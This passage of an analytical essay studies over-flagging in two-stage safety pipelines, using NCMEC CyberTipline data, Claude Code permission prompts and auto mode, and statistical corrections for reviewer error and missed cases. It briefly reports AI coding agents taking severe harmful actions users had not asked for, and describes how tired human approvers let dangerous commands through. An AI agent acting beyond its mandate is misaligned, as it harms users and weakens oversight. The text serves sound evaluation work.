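The yearly totals are a poor measure of over-flagging because many other things affect them. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. NCMEC also began letting companies bundle reports of the same viral content, which the advocacy group Fight the New Drug mentions as one reason for a large drop in 2024.

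| Change | Type | Reports affected |
|---|---|---|
| REPORT Act, 2024 | Law | In 2025, enticement reports rose 158% and trafficking reports 323% |
| Bundling of viral content | Counting | Part of the fall from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 |
| Encrypted messaging | Product design | Contributed to a 19% fall in 2024 |
| Amazon's loose matching | Detection | About 1.1 million in 2025, nearly all false |

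The 19%, which América TeVé attributes to NCMEC, is much smaller than the 43% drop in the raw total. It probably corrects for bundling.

Total reports to NCMEC rose by about 0.8 million between 2024 and 2025. Amazon's false reports exceeded that increase, so if most of them were new in 2025, reports from everyone else fell slightly. The false reports had a much larger effect on the count of reports linked to generative AI, which was 1.5 million but would have been about 0.4 million without them. Only about 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

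Newer detection tools can't explain any of these figures. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (October 2026) announced a language model that looks for harmless-seeming advertisements directing people to abuse material elsewhere, along with additional AI sweeps of advertising. Any extra reports from these tools will therefore appear in later totals.

The CyberTipline evidence therefore supports the first half of Takáts's argument better than the second. At least one company knowingly over-reported to avoid misses, and its reports gave police nothing they could act on. NCMEC also complained that innocuous images distract investigators from valid cases. But there is no count of how many more children police would have found if Amazon had reported less.

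### What a flood of flags does to the reviewer

Extra flags leave a reviewer less time for each one. In 40 hours, they could spend about two minutes on each of the 1,158 flags at the running example's higher threshold, but only 23 seconds on each of the 6,178 at the lower one.

True cases also fall from about one in 7 flags to one in 33. A reviewer who released all 6,178 flags without reading them would be right 97% of the time. This gives reviewers an incentive to skip the reading if their managers measure accuracy, and it can distort the work of conscientious reviewers as well.

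A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible treats releasing a harmful item as no worse than upholding a false alarm. Under the bell-curve model, such a reviewer with the same ability as the one in the running example (a d′ of 2.9) would uphold 80% of flags on harmful items at the higher threshold but only 61% at the lower one. Harmful items are rarer among the flags at the lower threshold, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to conclude that an item is more likely harmful than not. Lowering the threshold would therefore lead the screener to catch 30 more harmful items but the pipeline to stop 12 fewer (116 instead of 128), even without reviewer fatigue.

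Suppose fatigue lowers the original reviewer's sensitivity from 90% to 70% and changes nothing else. The reviewer then upholds 133 of the 190 flags on harmful items, instead of 171. The pipeline misses 67 harmful items instead of 29, and its overall sensitivity drops from 85.5% to 66.5%, well below the 80% the screener achieved alone. With the costs used earlier, the total rises from 1,003 to 1,763, almost as much as the 1,798 with no reviewer.

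A much smaller decline in sensitivity is enough to cancel the benefit of extra flagging. At 85% sensitivity, the pipeline's loss is 1,193, the same as at the higher threshold with a rested reviewer. The operator may not notice the decline. When sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the release rate rises only from 92.4% to 93.0%, because nearly all released flags are benign in both cases.

### People who approve an agent's commands

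Claude Code's permission prompts, which auto mode largely replaces, are an extreme version of the same problem. The rules that trigger them act as a screener, flagging nearly every command and file change for the user to review.

In March 2026, Anthropic warned that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of prompts by August, up from 93% in March. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they aren't approving everything by reflex, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

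Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 prompts (89%).

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' relative decline was much steeper than the drop from 90% to 70% in the worked example.

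| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little as a second line of defence, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had been softening-only reviewers, able to cancel the classifier's blocks, and had behaved as they did here, only 137 of the 937 blocks would have stood. People would presumably look harder at a command that came with a warning, so the real loss should be smaller, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

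The testers were probably less careful than they would have been on their own projects, because they worked in a test environment where they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If the command came late mainly for people who clicked through quickly, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to reverse easily, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to developers guarding their own work.

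Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because it covers only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, the auto mode share would be lower even if harm was equally common in both modes.

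Too many prompts also lead people to remove the reviewer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Caps, charges and priority by score

Takáts's first remedy, lowering fines for misses, is unattractive when a missed case could involve a weapon or an abused child. The alternatives are to limit the number of flags, penalize false ones, or help the reviewer find the true ones.

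The simplest option is a cap that lets the screener send the reviewer only, say, its 3,000 highest-scoring items. If its scores follow the bell curves from the previous section, those would include about 180 of the 200 harmful items. Sorting flags by score helps even without a cap, because a reviewer who starts with the highest scores does the most important work while still fresh. The 1,158 flags above the higher threshold contain 160 harmful items, while the other 5,020 contain only 30. The table uses the earlier costs and a sensitivity of 70% for a tired reviewer.

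| | Harmful items upheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, rested reviewer | 144 | 1,193 |
| Lower threshold, rested reviewer | 171 | 1,003 |
| Lower threshold, tired reviewer | 133 | 1,763 |
| Lower threshold, sorted, reviewer tired after 1,158 flags | 165 | 1,123 |
| Cap of 3,000 flags, rested reviewer | 162 | about 950 |

The cap performs best because the last few thousand flags contain too few harmful items to justify the extra reviews and false alarms, even when the reviewer is fresh. But a cap set in advance is vulnerable if benign items that look dangerous suddenly become common, because they push harmful items below the cut-off. An attacker could cause this on purpose by sending decoys. A cap that operators can raise during a surge is safer, provided they can also find more reviewers.

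Penalizing the screening team for each flagged item that the reviewer releases directly reduces its incentive to over-flag. Suppose the team's only penalty is 20 for each harmful item it passes, so it flags everything. The best threshold for the whole system was a 0.39% probability of harm. At that threshold, flagging an item reduces the team's expected penalty by 0.078, and the reviewer releases 95% of such items. A penalty of about 0.08 per released item, less than a two-hundredth of the penalty for a miss, would therefore make the team stop flagging below 0.39%. Even if a bad reviewer released every flagged item, the team's threshold would rise only to 0.41%.

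Training a screener on released flags is the equivalent for a model, but reviewers' mistakes do much more damage there. If reviewers let through 86% of the harmful items they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, most of the harmful flags would enter the training data labeled as benign. An operator should have someone recheck a sample of releases before using them as labels.

Charges between organisations carry a different risk, because they can discourage monitoring. Takáts proposed a fee for every report, with the money returned to the banks as a group so that the fee changes their incentives without taking money out of the industry. In his model, though, the lowest workable fine rises with the cost of reporting. US technology companies don't have to look for CSAM, so a company facing a fee could scan less.

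Publicity may work as a milder penalty for uninformative reports. NCMEC named twelve companies in its 2025 report because more than half of each one's reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened. In April 2026, Senator Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, and by August NCMEC had told him that all eight had taken "substantive measures" as a direct result, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The inquiry probably wasn't the only cause, because NCMEC had already seen significant improvements from Amazon's AI division, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026.

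Prioritizing flags by score has the firmest theoretical support, because the government in Takáts's model loses information only when all reports look the same. A bank that could attach a reliable score to each report could report everything and still tell the government which reports to investigate. The same applies to a screener that gives its reviewer a reliable score with each flag.

However, a team that is penalized for misses has a reason to exaggerate its scores, which would make them as uninformative as the moderator's inflated severity grades. If flags are sorted by score, the reviewer also always reaches the same kinds of item last, when tired, or never reaches them, so harmful items that look mild would keep getting through. Mixing a few randomly chosen low-scoring flags into the start of each shift would give some of them a careful reading and show how much harmful material is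 at the bottom of the queue.

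## What a release rate says about the first stage

Pipelines record the release rate automatically, which makes it a convenient measure of over-flagging, but it depends on the reviewer's mistakes as well as the first stage's. If the reviewer releases 92% of flags, the share that were actually false could be higher or lower. When a reviewer can lower severity grades but not raise them, even random mistakes make an accurate first stage look too harsh.

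Three 2026 studies, of clinical notes, product videos and scientific papers, show parts of this problem in practice. None tests a safety pipeline, so their rates may not carry over to one.

### Released flags and false flags

Suppose a screener flags 100 items and all of them are harmful. A reviewer who upholds 90% of true flags will release 10 of them, so the release rate is 10% even though the screener raised no false alarms.

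Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of upholding false flags, which lowers the release rate. The release rate equals the share of false flags only if reviewers make both mistakes equally often. In the running example, the reviewer wrongly releases 19 harmful items and wrongly upholds about 299 benign ones, so the release rate is 92.4% although 96.9% of the flags are false. With this reviewer, the release rate understates the share of false flags when flag precision is below one third and overstates it when precision is higher.

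In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to check clinical notes that an AI system has written from recorded consultations. One model lists the medical facts in the transcript, and another looks for each fact in the note and flags those it can't find. A softening-only step, the "second look", then examines only the flagged facts and can remove a flag by quoting the passage of the note that contains the fact.

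The second look released 79 of 299 flagged facts, a release rate of 26.4%. The pipeline accepted a release only if the words quoted to support it appeared in the note, and all the quotes passed. This check rules out invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not state the flagged fact.

The rescues made almost no difference to the pipeline's verdicts on whole notes. With false alarms held to 10% or less, it caught 24 of the 131 notes with a deliberate omission, compared with 23 without the second look. The 26.4% is consistent with two explanations. The second look may have rescued some real omissions along with the false ones. Or nearly all the rescues may have been right but made no difference, because Fox and colleagues compared each flawed note with an otherwise identical intact one, and a false flag would usually appear on both.

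### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

If the operator knows how often the reviewer errs, a short formula recovers flag precision from the share of flags upheld. Call that share u; it is one minus the release rate. As before, s2 is the share of flags on harmful items that the reviewer upholds, and f2 is the share of flags on benign items. The upheld flags are a mixture of the two:

u = precision × s2 + (1 − precision) × f2

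Solving for precision gives

precision = (u − f2) / (s2 − f2)

This is a standard correction in epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. Here the flagged items are the population, the reviewer is the test, and harm is the disease.

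In the running example, u is 7.61%, s2 is 90% and f2 is 5%. The formula gives 2.61 / 85, or 3.08%, which matches the 190 harmful items among 6,178 flags.

Treating the reviewer's verdicts as the truth amounts to setting s2 to 100% and f2 to zero. The formula then returns u, so the estimated precision is 7.61%, about two and a half times the real figure.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and small errors in f2 change the result a lot when most flags are false. The table holds u at 7.61% and s2 at 90%.

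| Assumed f2 | Estimated precision | Implied harmful items among 6,178 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.3% | 328 |
| 4% | 4.2% | 260 |
| 5% (correct) | 3.08% | 190 |
| 6% | 1.9% | 119 |
| 7% | 0.7% | 46 |
| 8% | −0.5% | none possible |

An operator who believes f2 is 4% would estimate 260 harmful flags, more than the 200 harmful items in the whole stream. Errors in s2 affect the estimate much less here, since any value from 80% to 100% gives a precision between 2.8% and 3.5%.

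The negative estimate in the last row is a warning about the assumed error rates. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, treats results below zero or above one as inconsistent with those rates. But this check detects only large errors in the assumptions. An assumed f2 of 7% gives a believable estimate that is wrong by a factor of four.

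When precision is high, s2 matters more. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, the second look upheld 220 of 299 flags, so u is 73.6%. If it upheld 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones, precision before the second look was 81%. If it upheld only 75% of true flags and still 5% of false ones, precision was 98%, and nearly all the releases were mistakes. If it upheld 90% of true flags and 50% of false ones, precision was 59%. These error rates are invented, but they show how little we can infer about precision from the release rate when nobody has measured the reviewer's error rates.

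A very high release rate is more informative. Since f2 can't be negative, flag precision is at most u / s2. The second stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ released about 99% of what the probe flagged, so u was about 0.9%. Even if the second stage upheld only half of the flags on harmful exchanges, at most 1.8% of the probe's flags were correct. Almost all of the probe's flags were therefore false, unless the second stage missed most of the harmful exchanges it reviewed. As before, low precision alone doesn't show inflation.

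### Measuring the reviewer's error rates

To estimate s2 and f2, an operator needs the reviewer's verdicts on a sample of items whose true status is known. The items should be ones that this screener flagged at its current threshold, since ordinary benign items are easier to clear. If the operator uses ordinary benign items instead and finds that the reviewer wrongly upholds only 1% of them, the formula gives a precision of 7.4% in the running example, more than twice the true figure.

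Harmful flags are rare, so an operator in the running example would have to label about 1,600 random flags to find 50 harmful ones. Sampling upheld and released flags separately requires less labeling, as long as the calculation corrects for the separate sampling.

Suppose the operator labels 200 of the 470 upheld flags and 200 of the 5,708 released ones. Typical results would be:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled benign | Flags each label represents |
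|---|---|---|---|
| 200 upheld flags | 73 | 127 | 2.35 |
| 200 released flags | 1 | 199 | 28.5 |

Without weights, f2 comes out at 127 out of 326, or 39%. This is too high because upheld flags make up half of the sample but under 8% of all flags. Weighting each sampled flag by the number of flags it represents gives the correct figure, about 298 out of 5,978, or 5.0%.

The estimate of s2 is less reliable. The weighted estimate is 86%, but it depends on the one harmful item found among the 200 released flags. It would be 100% if the operator had found none, and 75% if the operator had found two. The only real way to make it more reliable is to label more released flags. When precision is this low, s2 has little effect on estimated precision, but it greatly affects the estimate of how much harm the reviewer lets through.

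#### Labels from people who haven't seen the flags

The people who label the sample shouldn't know what the screener or the reviewer decided. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated video adverts, shows how much that knowledge can matter. AI judges flagged problems in 120 adverts, such as a product with the wrong shape or garbled text on its label. Five reviewers then accepted or rejected each finding. They could also add problems the judges had missed, so this wasn't softening-only review.

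Two reviewers later went through 60 of the same adverts with the judges' findings hidden. On average, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, compared with 58% by majority verdict when the findings were on screen. One of the two had also taken part in the original round two weeks earlier. That reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings on screen and 19% without them.

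Longer reviews didn't close the gap. The median review took 4.1 minutes when the findings were shown. When they were hidden, reviews at least that long still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority on the same adverts.

Seeing the findings may have helped reviewers notice real defects, or led them to see defects that weren't there. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much of each occurred, because they had no independent labels for these adverts. Either way, an operator who shows labellers the flags will probably record more of them as correct than one who hides them.

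The same study shows how hard it is to infer precision from an acceptance rate. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. On a separate set of 120 scenes, labelled before any judge existed, only 26 of the judge's 56 flags were correct (46%). Both figures could be right. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the main round but only 47% in the labelled set, so the main round probably contained more defects.

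In the labelled set, the judge caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and flagged 30 of 91 clean ones. If those rates held in the main round, about 65% of its scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were correct. If the reviewers who couldn't see the findings were right instead, at most 37% of the flags were correct, assuming the judge flagged the 60 adverts at the usual rate. Both estimates are rough, and reviewers' 75% acceptance rate is compatible with either.

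The reviewers' acceptance rate also varied with the type of problem. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. If a reviewer's error rates also differ by type of flag, a single pair of values for s2 and f2 will become inaccurate when the mix of types changes. An operator can avoid this by estimating precision separately for each type.

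Independent labels also contain errors. Pairs of labellers in this study agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.51, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and the researchers excluded 26 scenes on which the votes were split. Excluding hard cases tends to make error rates look lower than they would be across everything flagged. Keeping those cases and having more people label them is safer.

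A few mislabelled items can substantially change the precision estimate. Suppose an operator applied auto mode's rates (an s2 of about 89% and an f2 of about 4.7%) to a deployment in which stage two upheld 6% of flags, giving an estimated precision of 1.5%. If 10 of the roughly 40 upheld calls in Anthropic's test were in fact harmful, f2 would be 3.6% and the estimate would almost double, to 2.8%.

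#### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

The formula treats s2 and f2 as exact. The Bristol Vaccine Centre warns that this is rarely realistic and describes three ways to include the uncertainty in both values: Lang and Reiczigel's method for calculating intervals, resampling combined with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and a full Bayesian model.

Resampling is probably the easiest method to follow. The operator describes each rate with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how well each value between 0 and 1 fits the data. If the reviewer upheld x of n labelled items, Ausvet sets the curve's two parameters to x + 1 and n − x + 1. The operator then draws one value for each rate, calculates precision, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

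Suppose the reviewer upheld 20 of 400 flags labelled benign and 45 of 50 labelled harmful. The distribution for f2 then has parameters 21 and 381, and the one for s2 has parameters 46 and 6. With the running example's u, the interval for precision is about 0% to 5%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in f2, so labelling more benign flags would narrow the interval fastest.

Labelling 400 random flags would do slightly better. About 12 would be harmful, which gives a precision of 3% with an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, and this requires no knowledge of the reviewer. The correction is therefore most useful when an operator can measure the reviewer's error rates once and apply them to many weeks of release rates, or when an outsider has only the release rate and published error rates. Reusing error rates is safe only while the threshold, the traffic and the reviewer stay much the same, and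 fatigue alone can change how a reviewer performs.

### One-sided noise in severity grades

Severity grades have the same problem. Suppose the true severity of every item is 3 and the screener correctly grades each one 3. The reviewer's own grade for each item is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, so it is right on average. If the reviewer can raise or lower grades, the final grades average 3. If the reviewer can only lower them, the items the reviewer would grade 4 stay at 3, and the final grades average 2.67, the mean of 2, 3 and 3.

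The average grade fell by a third of a point and the reviewer downgraded a third of the items, although the screener made no mistakes. The next table shows the results for the same reviewer when the screener is biased.

| Screener's grade (true severity 3) | Screener's bias | Average change, reviewer can only lower | Average change, reviewer can move both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
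| 3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Two-way review measures the bias exactly in all three cases. One-way review measures it correctly only when the screener grades so high that the reviewer never wants to go higher. Under one-way review, a screener that is consistently too lenient looks perfect, because the reviewer can't raise its grades and so never changes anything.

If the screener is unbiased and its noise follows a bell curve, one-way review lowers the average grade by about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. An operator who mistakes this fall for bias may make matters worse. Suppose the standard deviation is one grade and the operator tells the screener to grade 0.4 lower. Reviewers will still lower the average by another 0.23, so the final grades will be 0.63 too low instead of 0.4. Because one-way review with this kind of noise always produces some fall, the operator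 could keep correcting for an upward bias that the screener never had.

Any rule that keeps the lower of two noisy grades has the same effect. When Fox and colleagues built their test set, two models graded how much each missing fact mattered, and the researchers used the lower grade for the 93 of 613 facts on which the models disagreed. If every disagreement was by a single grade, this rule made the average about 0.08 of a grade lower than it would have been if they had averaged the two models' grades. The difference is small because the models followed a detailed written rubric. Without one, two models grading the same details agreed barely more often than chance.

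### Blind re-review in both directions

An operator can separate real bias from one-sided noise by having a random sample regraded without the one-way restriction. The re-reviewer can use the whole scale and sees the item and the grading instructions, but not the screener's grade or the first reviewer's decision. The operator then subtracts the new grades from the screener's. The differences cancel out if the screener is unbiased relative to the re-reviewer, but if the screener grades too high, more of the new grades will be lower than higher.

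With the noise in the example above, 100 items are enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.16 of a grade, so the operator could easily tell a bias of a third of a grade from no bias. The re-reviewer's grades are only for measurement, so live cases can stay under softening-only review.

The sample has to cover all the screener's grades. If it contains only items with high grades, it will include many that the screener overrated by chance, and the new grades will be lower even if the screener is right on average. Re-reviewers also can't raise a grade that is already at the top of the scale. Binary flags have the same limit, so the sample should include both flagged and unflagged items. Including unflagged items also gives the operator a chance to find harmful ones that the screener missed.

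A small check by Fox and colleagues shows the problem with sampling only from the top of the scale. The pipeline had given ten missing facts its highest grade, critical. A doctor who co-wrote the paper regraded them without seeing the pipeline's grades and called only one critical. After seeing those grades and reconsidering the context, the doctor called six critical. Because all ten had started at the top, the regrade could only confirm or lower them, so even an unbiased grader would have looked somewhat too severe.

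The jump from one to six also shows the drawback of hiding information. About half of the increase came from context the doctor hadn't weighed in a fast first pass, and the rest may reflect second thoughts or the influence of the pipeline's grade. A re-reviewer should have as much time and evidence as the first grader, with only the earlier verdicts hidden.

Re-review measures the screener against a particular person, who may also be biased. Fox and colleagues also had two doctors apply their rubric to findings from a separate audit of clinical notes. The doctors matched the existing grades on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away, but one tended to grade higher and the other lower. An operator relying on either doctor alone would have found a small bias and might have "corrected" it in the wrong direction. If several re-reviewers graded some of the same items, the operator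 could see how much of an apparent bias comes from the re-reviewer.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which twelve AI systems reviewed 30 scientific papers containing 357 inserted errors. A panel of three language models decided whether each review had found each error. One model then judged again the cases where the panel was split or unsure, rather than a random sample. It had access to the whole paper and could change "found" to "missed" or the reverse.

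The panel made 4,084 decisions, and about 35% went to this second stage. The second stage confirmed 92.3% of those and reversed the rest, about 110 decisions or 2.7% of the total. Because reversals can go in either direction, noise in the second stage doesn't automatically lower detection rates, whereas it would under softening-only review. The overall detection rate wouldn't change if 55 reversals went each way, but it would move by 2.7 points if all 110 went the same way. An operator therefore needs the count in each direction as well as the total.

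The 2.7% also doesn't measure how often the panel was wrong, because Zubeldia and colleagues sent only doubtful cases to the second stage. The roughly 2,660 confident decisions could not be reversed, even if they were mistaken. The model that rejudged the doubtful cases was also one of the three panel members, so it may have repeated some of its own errors. Sending a few hundred random confident decisions to a different model, without showing it the panel's verdicts, would show how often the panel's confident decisions are wrong.

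## How to correct flag rates for misses, base rates and threshold changes

Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes gives the precision of the flags, but it leaves out every item the screener passed. An operator may also want to know how much harm the screener misses, how common harm is in the traffic, or how many flags the screener raises only because a reviewer follows. By default, softening-only review produces none of the data needed to estimate these quantities.

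### Misses

Suppose the operator in the running example checks all 6,178 flags carefully and finds the 190 harmful ones. Nobody checks the other 93,822 items, so the only known harmful items are the ones the screener flagged. Its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 95%. Even if users complain about two of the ten missed items, the apparent sensitivity drops only to 99%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises because doctors usually give the definitive test only to patients who screen positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the screening test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased as long as only the screening result determines who gets the definitive test. A random sample of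 flags therefore gives a sound estimate of precision but no estimate of sensitivity.

Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity was 91% (50 of 55 cancers). But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling the biopsy results up to each full group gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

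For a screener, the same correction is

sensitivity = (precision × flagged items) / (precision × flagged items + miss share × unflagged items)

where the miss share is the proportion of unflagged items that are harmful. Estimating it means labelling a sample of unflagged items.

The correction becomes unreliable when the sample contains very few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a self-collected swab test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. They calculate that a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%.

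This problem is worse in safety pipelines. In the running example, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged items contains 0.5 harmful items on average and is more likely than not to contain none. An operator who finds none will estimate a sensitivity of 100%, while one who finds a single harmful item will estimate 19 misses and a sensitivity of 91%.

It is better to report an upper bound. If more than about 0.06% of the unflagged items were harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain at least one harmful item at least 95% of the time. An operator who finds none can therefore report a 95% upper bound of 0.06% (approximately three divided by the sample size), which is 56 of the 93,822 items. Sensitivity could then be as low as 190 out of 246, or 77%.

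Pooling samples over time narrows the range. Suppose the operator labels 5,000 unflagged items from each of ten similar batches and finds five harmful ones in total. The estimate is then about nine misses per batch, with a 95% interval of 3 to 22, and sensitivity is between about 90% and 98%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, pooled years in this way to estimate what share of relevant reports its keyword filter found. The researchers reasoned that this share depends on how police write, not on the year. A safety team can't pool over such long periods because attackers change their methods to get past a filter.

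User reports put an upper bound on sensitivity. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that every confirmed report of something a platform wrongly left up is a known miss, even if few users report. If users report six of the ten missed items in the running example and the operator confirms them, the screener's sensitivity is at most 190 out of 196, or 97%. The operator has to judge reported items by the same policy and evidence as the original decisions, and should allow for some mistaken confirmations.

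Precision can mislead on its own because it doesn't measure how many unsafe posts were missed. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), human annotators agreed that 83.7% of the posts in a sample labelled by the social network's moderation service were unsafe. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts from the whole network, the service had flagged only 22.2% of those that annotators considered unsafe. The second figure is less certain because it depends only on the unsafe posts among those 1,000.

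### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

Most missed items should score just below the flagging threshold. If the running example's scores follow the bell curves used earlier, the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged items contain about seven of the ten missed items. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, the classifier left borderline add-ons out of the count of vulnerable ones, but a manual check of 50 of them found 22 with real vulnerabilities.

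The operator can therefore use more of the 5,000 labels on high-scoring items, as long as every item has some chance of selection. The operator then weights each label by one divided by the item's chance of selection, which is the number of items the label represents.

| Unflagged items, by score | Number of items | Labels | Items each label represents | Expected misses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
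| Highest | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Lowest | 63,822 | 1,000 | 64 | 0.4 |

A typical result is two harmful items in the highest group and none elsewhere. Each item in that group has a weight of 5, so the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10 misses. Without the weights, a rate of 2 in 5,000 would give an estimate of 38 misses and a sensitivity of 84% instead of 95%.

This design has an 85% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 42% for a simple random sample of the same size. It also reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 13 misses to 9, roughly as much as doubling the random sample would. If the operator finds no harmful items and the misses are spread as the bell curves predict, the upper bound is 18 misses rather than 56, and sensitivity is at least 91%.

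That tighter bound depends on the assumed spread. All 1,000 items labeled in the lowest group were harmless, but that result alone is consistent with up to about 190 misses there, and one harmful item among the 1,000 would have added 64 to the estimate. Attackers try to get these confidently safe scores, so the lowest group is the wrong place to cut back on labeling.

Putting too many of the labels on borderline items can make the estimate worse. With 4,000 labels on the highest 10,000 items and 1,000 on all the rest, the standard error is about 15 misses, more than for a simple random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same tradeoff on a content platform, where favouring high-risk posts finds more violations but can make the sample less informative overall. The platform's method also gives any post without a risk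 score a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new posts stay in the sample.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain from a simulation. The researchers estimated how well a language model found the few paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. They divided the paragraphs into ten groups by the model's predicted probability and drew 60 from each. After weighting, estimates of the model's sensitivity had a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the theoretically best sample would contain only the classifier's mistakes, which nobody can identify before labelling, so scores are only a substitute.

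The weights matter whenever a sample over-represents risky items. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 38.7% of a hand-categorised sample had vulnerabilities, but the sample deliberately over-represented add-ons containing scripts, which made up 40% of the sample and 11.5% of the full collection. Weighting for this and for the source of each add-on lowered the estimate to 27.3%.

A sample that favors likely problems can't give an overall miss rate unless it is weighted. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, tested 300 of the 37,983 web pages that an audit had passed over, choosing mainly types of page likely to have problems. A language model found something worth reviewing on 100 of them, though a person would still have to confirm those findings. Möller warns against applying that one-third rate to all the pages, which would give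 about 12,700 misses. The rate was 1 in 30 for ordinary low-signal pages and 99 in 270 for the other types. If ordinary pages made up 80% of the total, for example, the weighted rate would be about 10%.

### Base rates

When the threshold falls in the running example, the first-stage flag rate rises from 1.16% to 6.18%. A reader who sees only those two figures may conclude that harm has become five times as common. The correction used earlier for the reviewer's verdicts also works for the screener's flags:

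base rate = (flag rate − f1) / (s1 − f1)

The corrected rate is (flag rate − f1) / (s1 − f1), where s1 and f1 are the screener's sensitivity and false positive rate. This is (1.158% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) at the higher threshold and (6.178% − 6%) / (95% − 6%) at the lower one. Both give 0.2%, so the rate of harm hasn't changed.

In practice, nobody knows f1 accurately enough to use the formula on rare harm. If the operator believes f1 is 5.9% when it is actually 6%, the estimated base rate at the lower threshold is 0.31%, about 50% above the true rate. If the operator believes f1 is 6.1%, the estimate is 0.09%. To measure the base rate to within 0.05 percentage points with this formula, the operator would have to run the screener on about 1.1 million items known to be benign, eleven times the number of items in the whole example.

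The final rate is a better starting point because it contains far fewer false alarms. In the example, the pipeline stops 0.47% of items. Its sensitivity is 85.5% and its false positive rate is 0.3%, so the formula again gives 0.2%. If the assumed false positive rate is a tenth too low, the estimate becomes 0.24%. The same proportional error at the first stage would give 0.87%.

The most direct method is to estimate the number of harmful items from random samples. The 400 randomly chosen flags from the previous section give an estimate of about 190 harmful flags, with a range of 105 to 320, and the sample of unflagged items gives an estimate of the misses to add. The total is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

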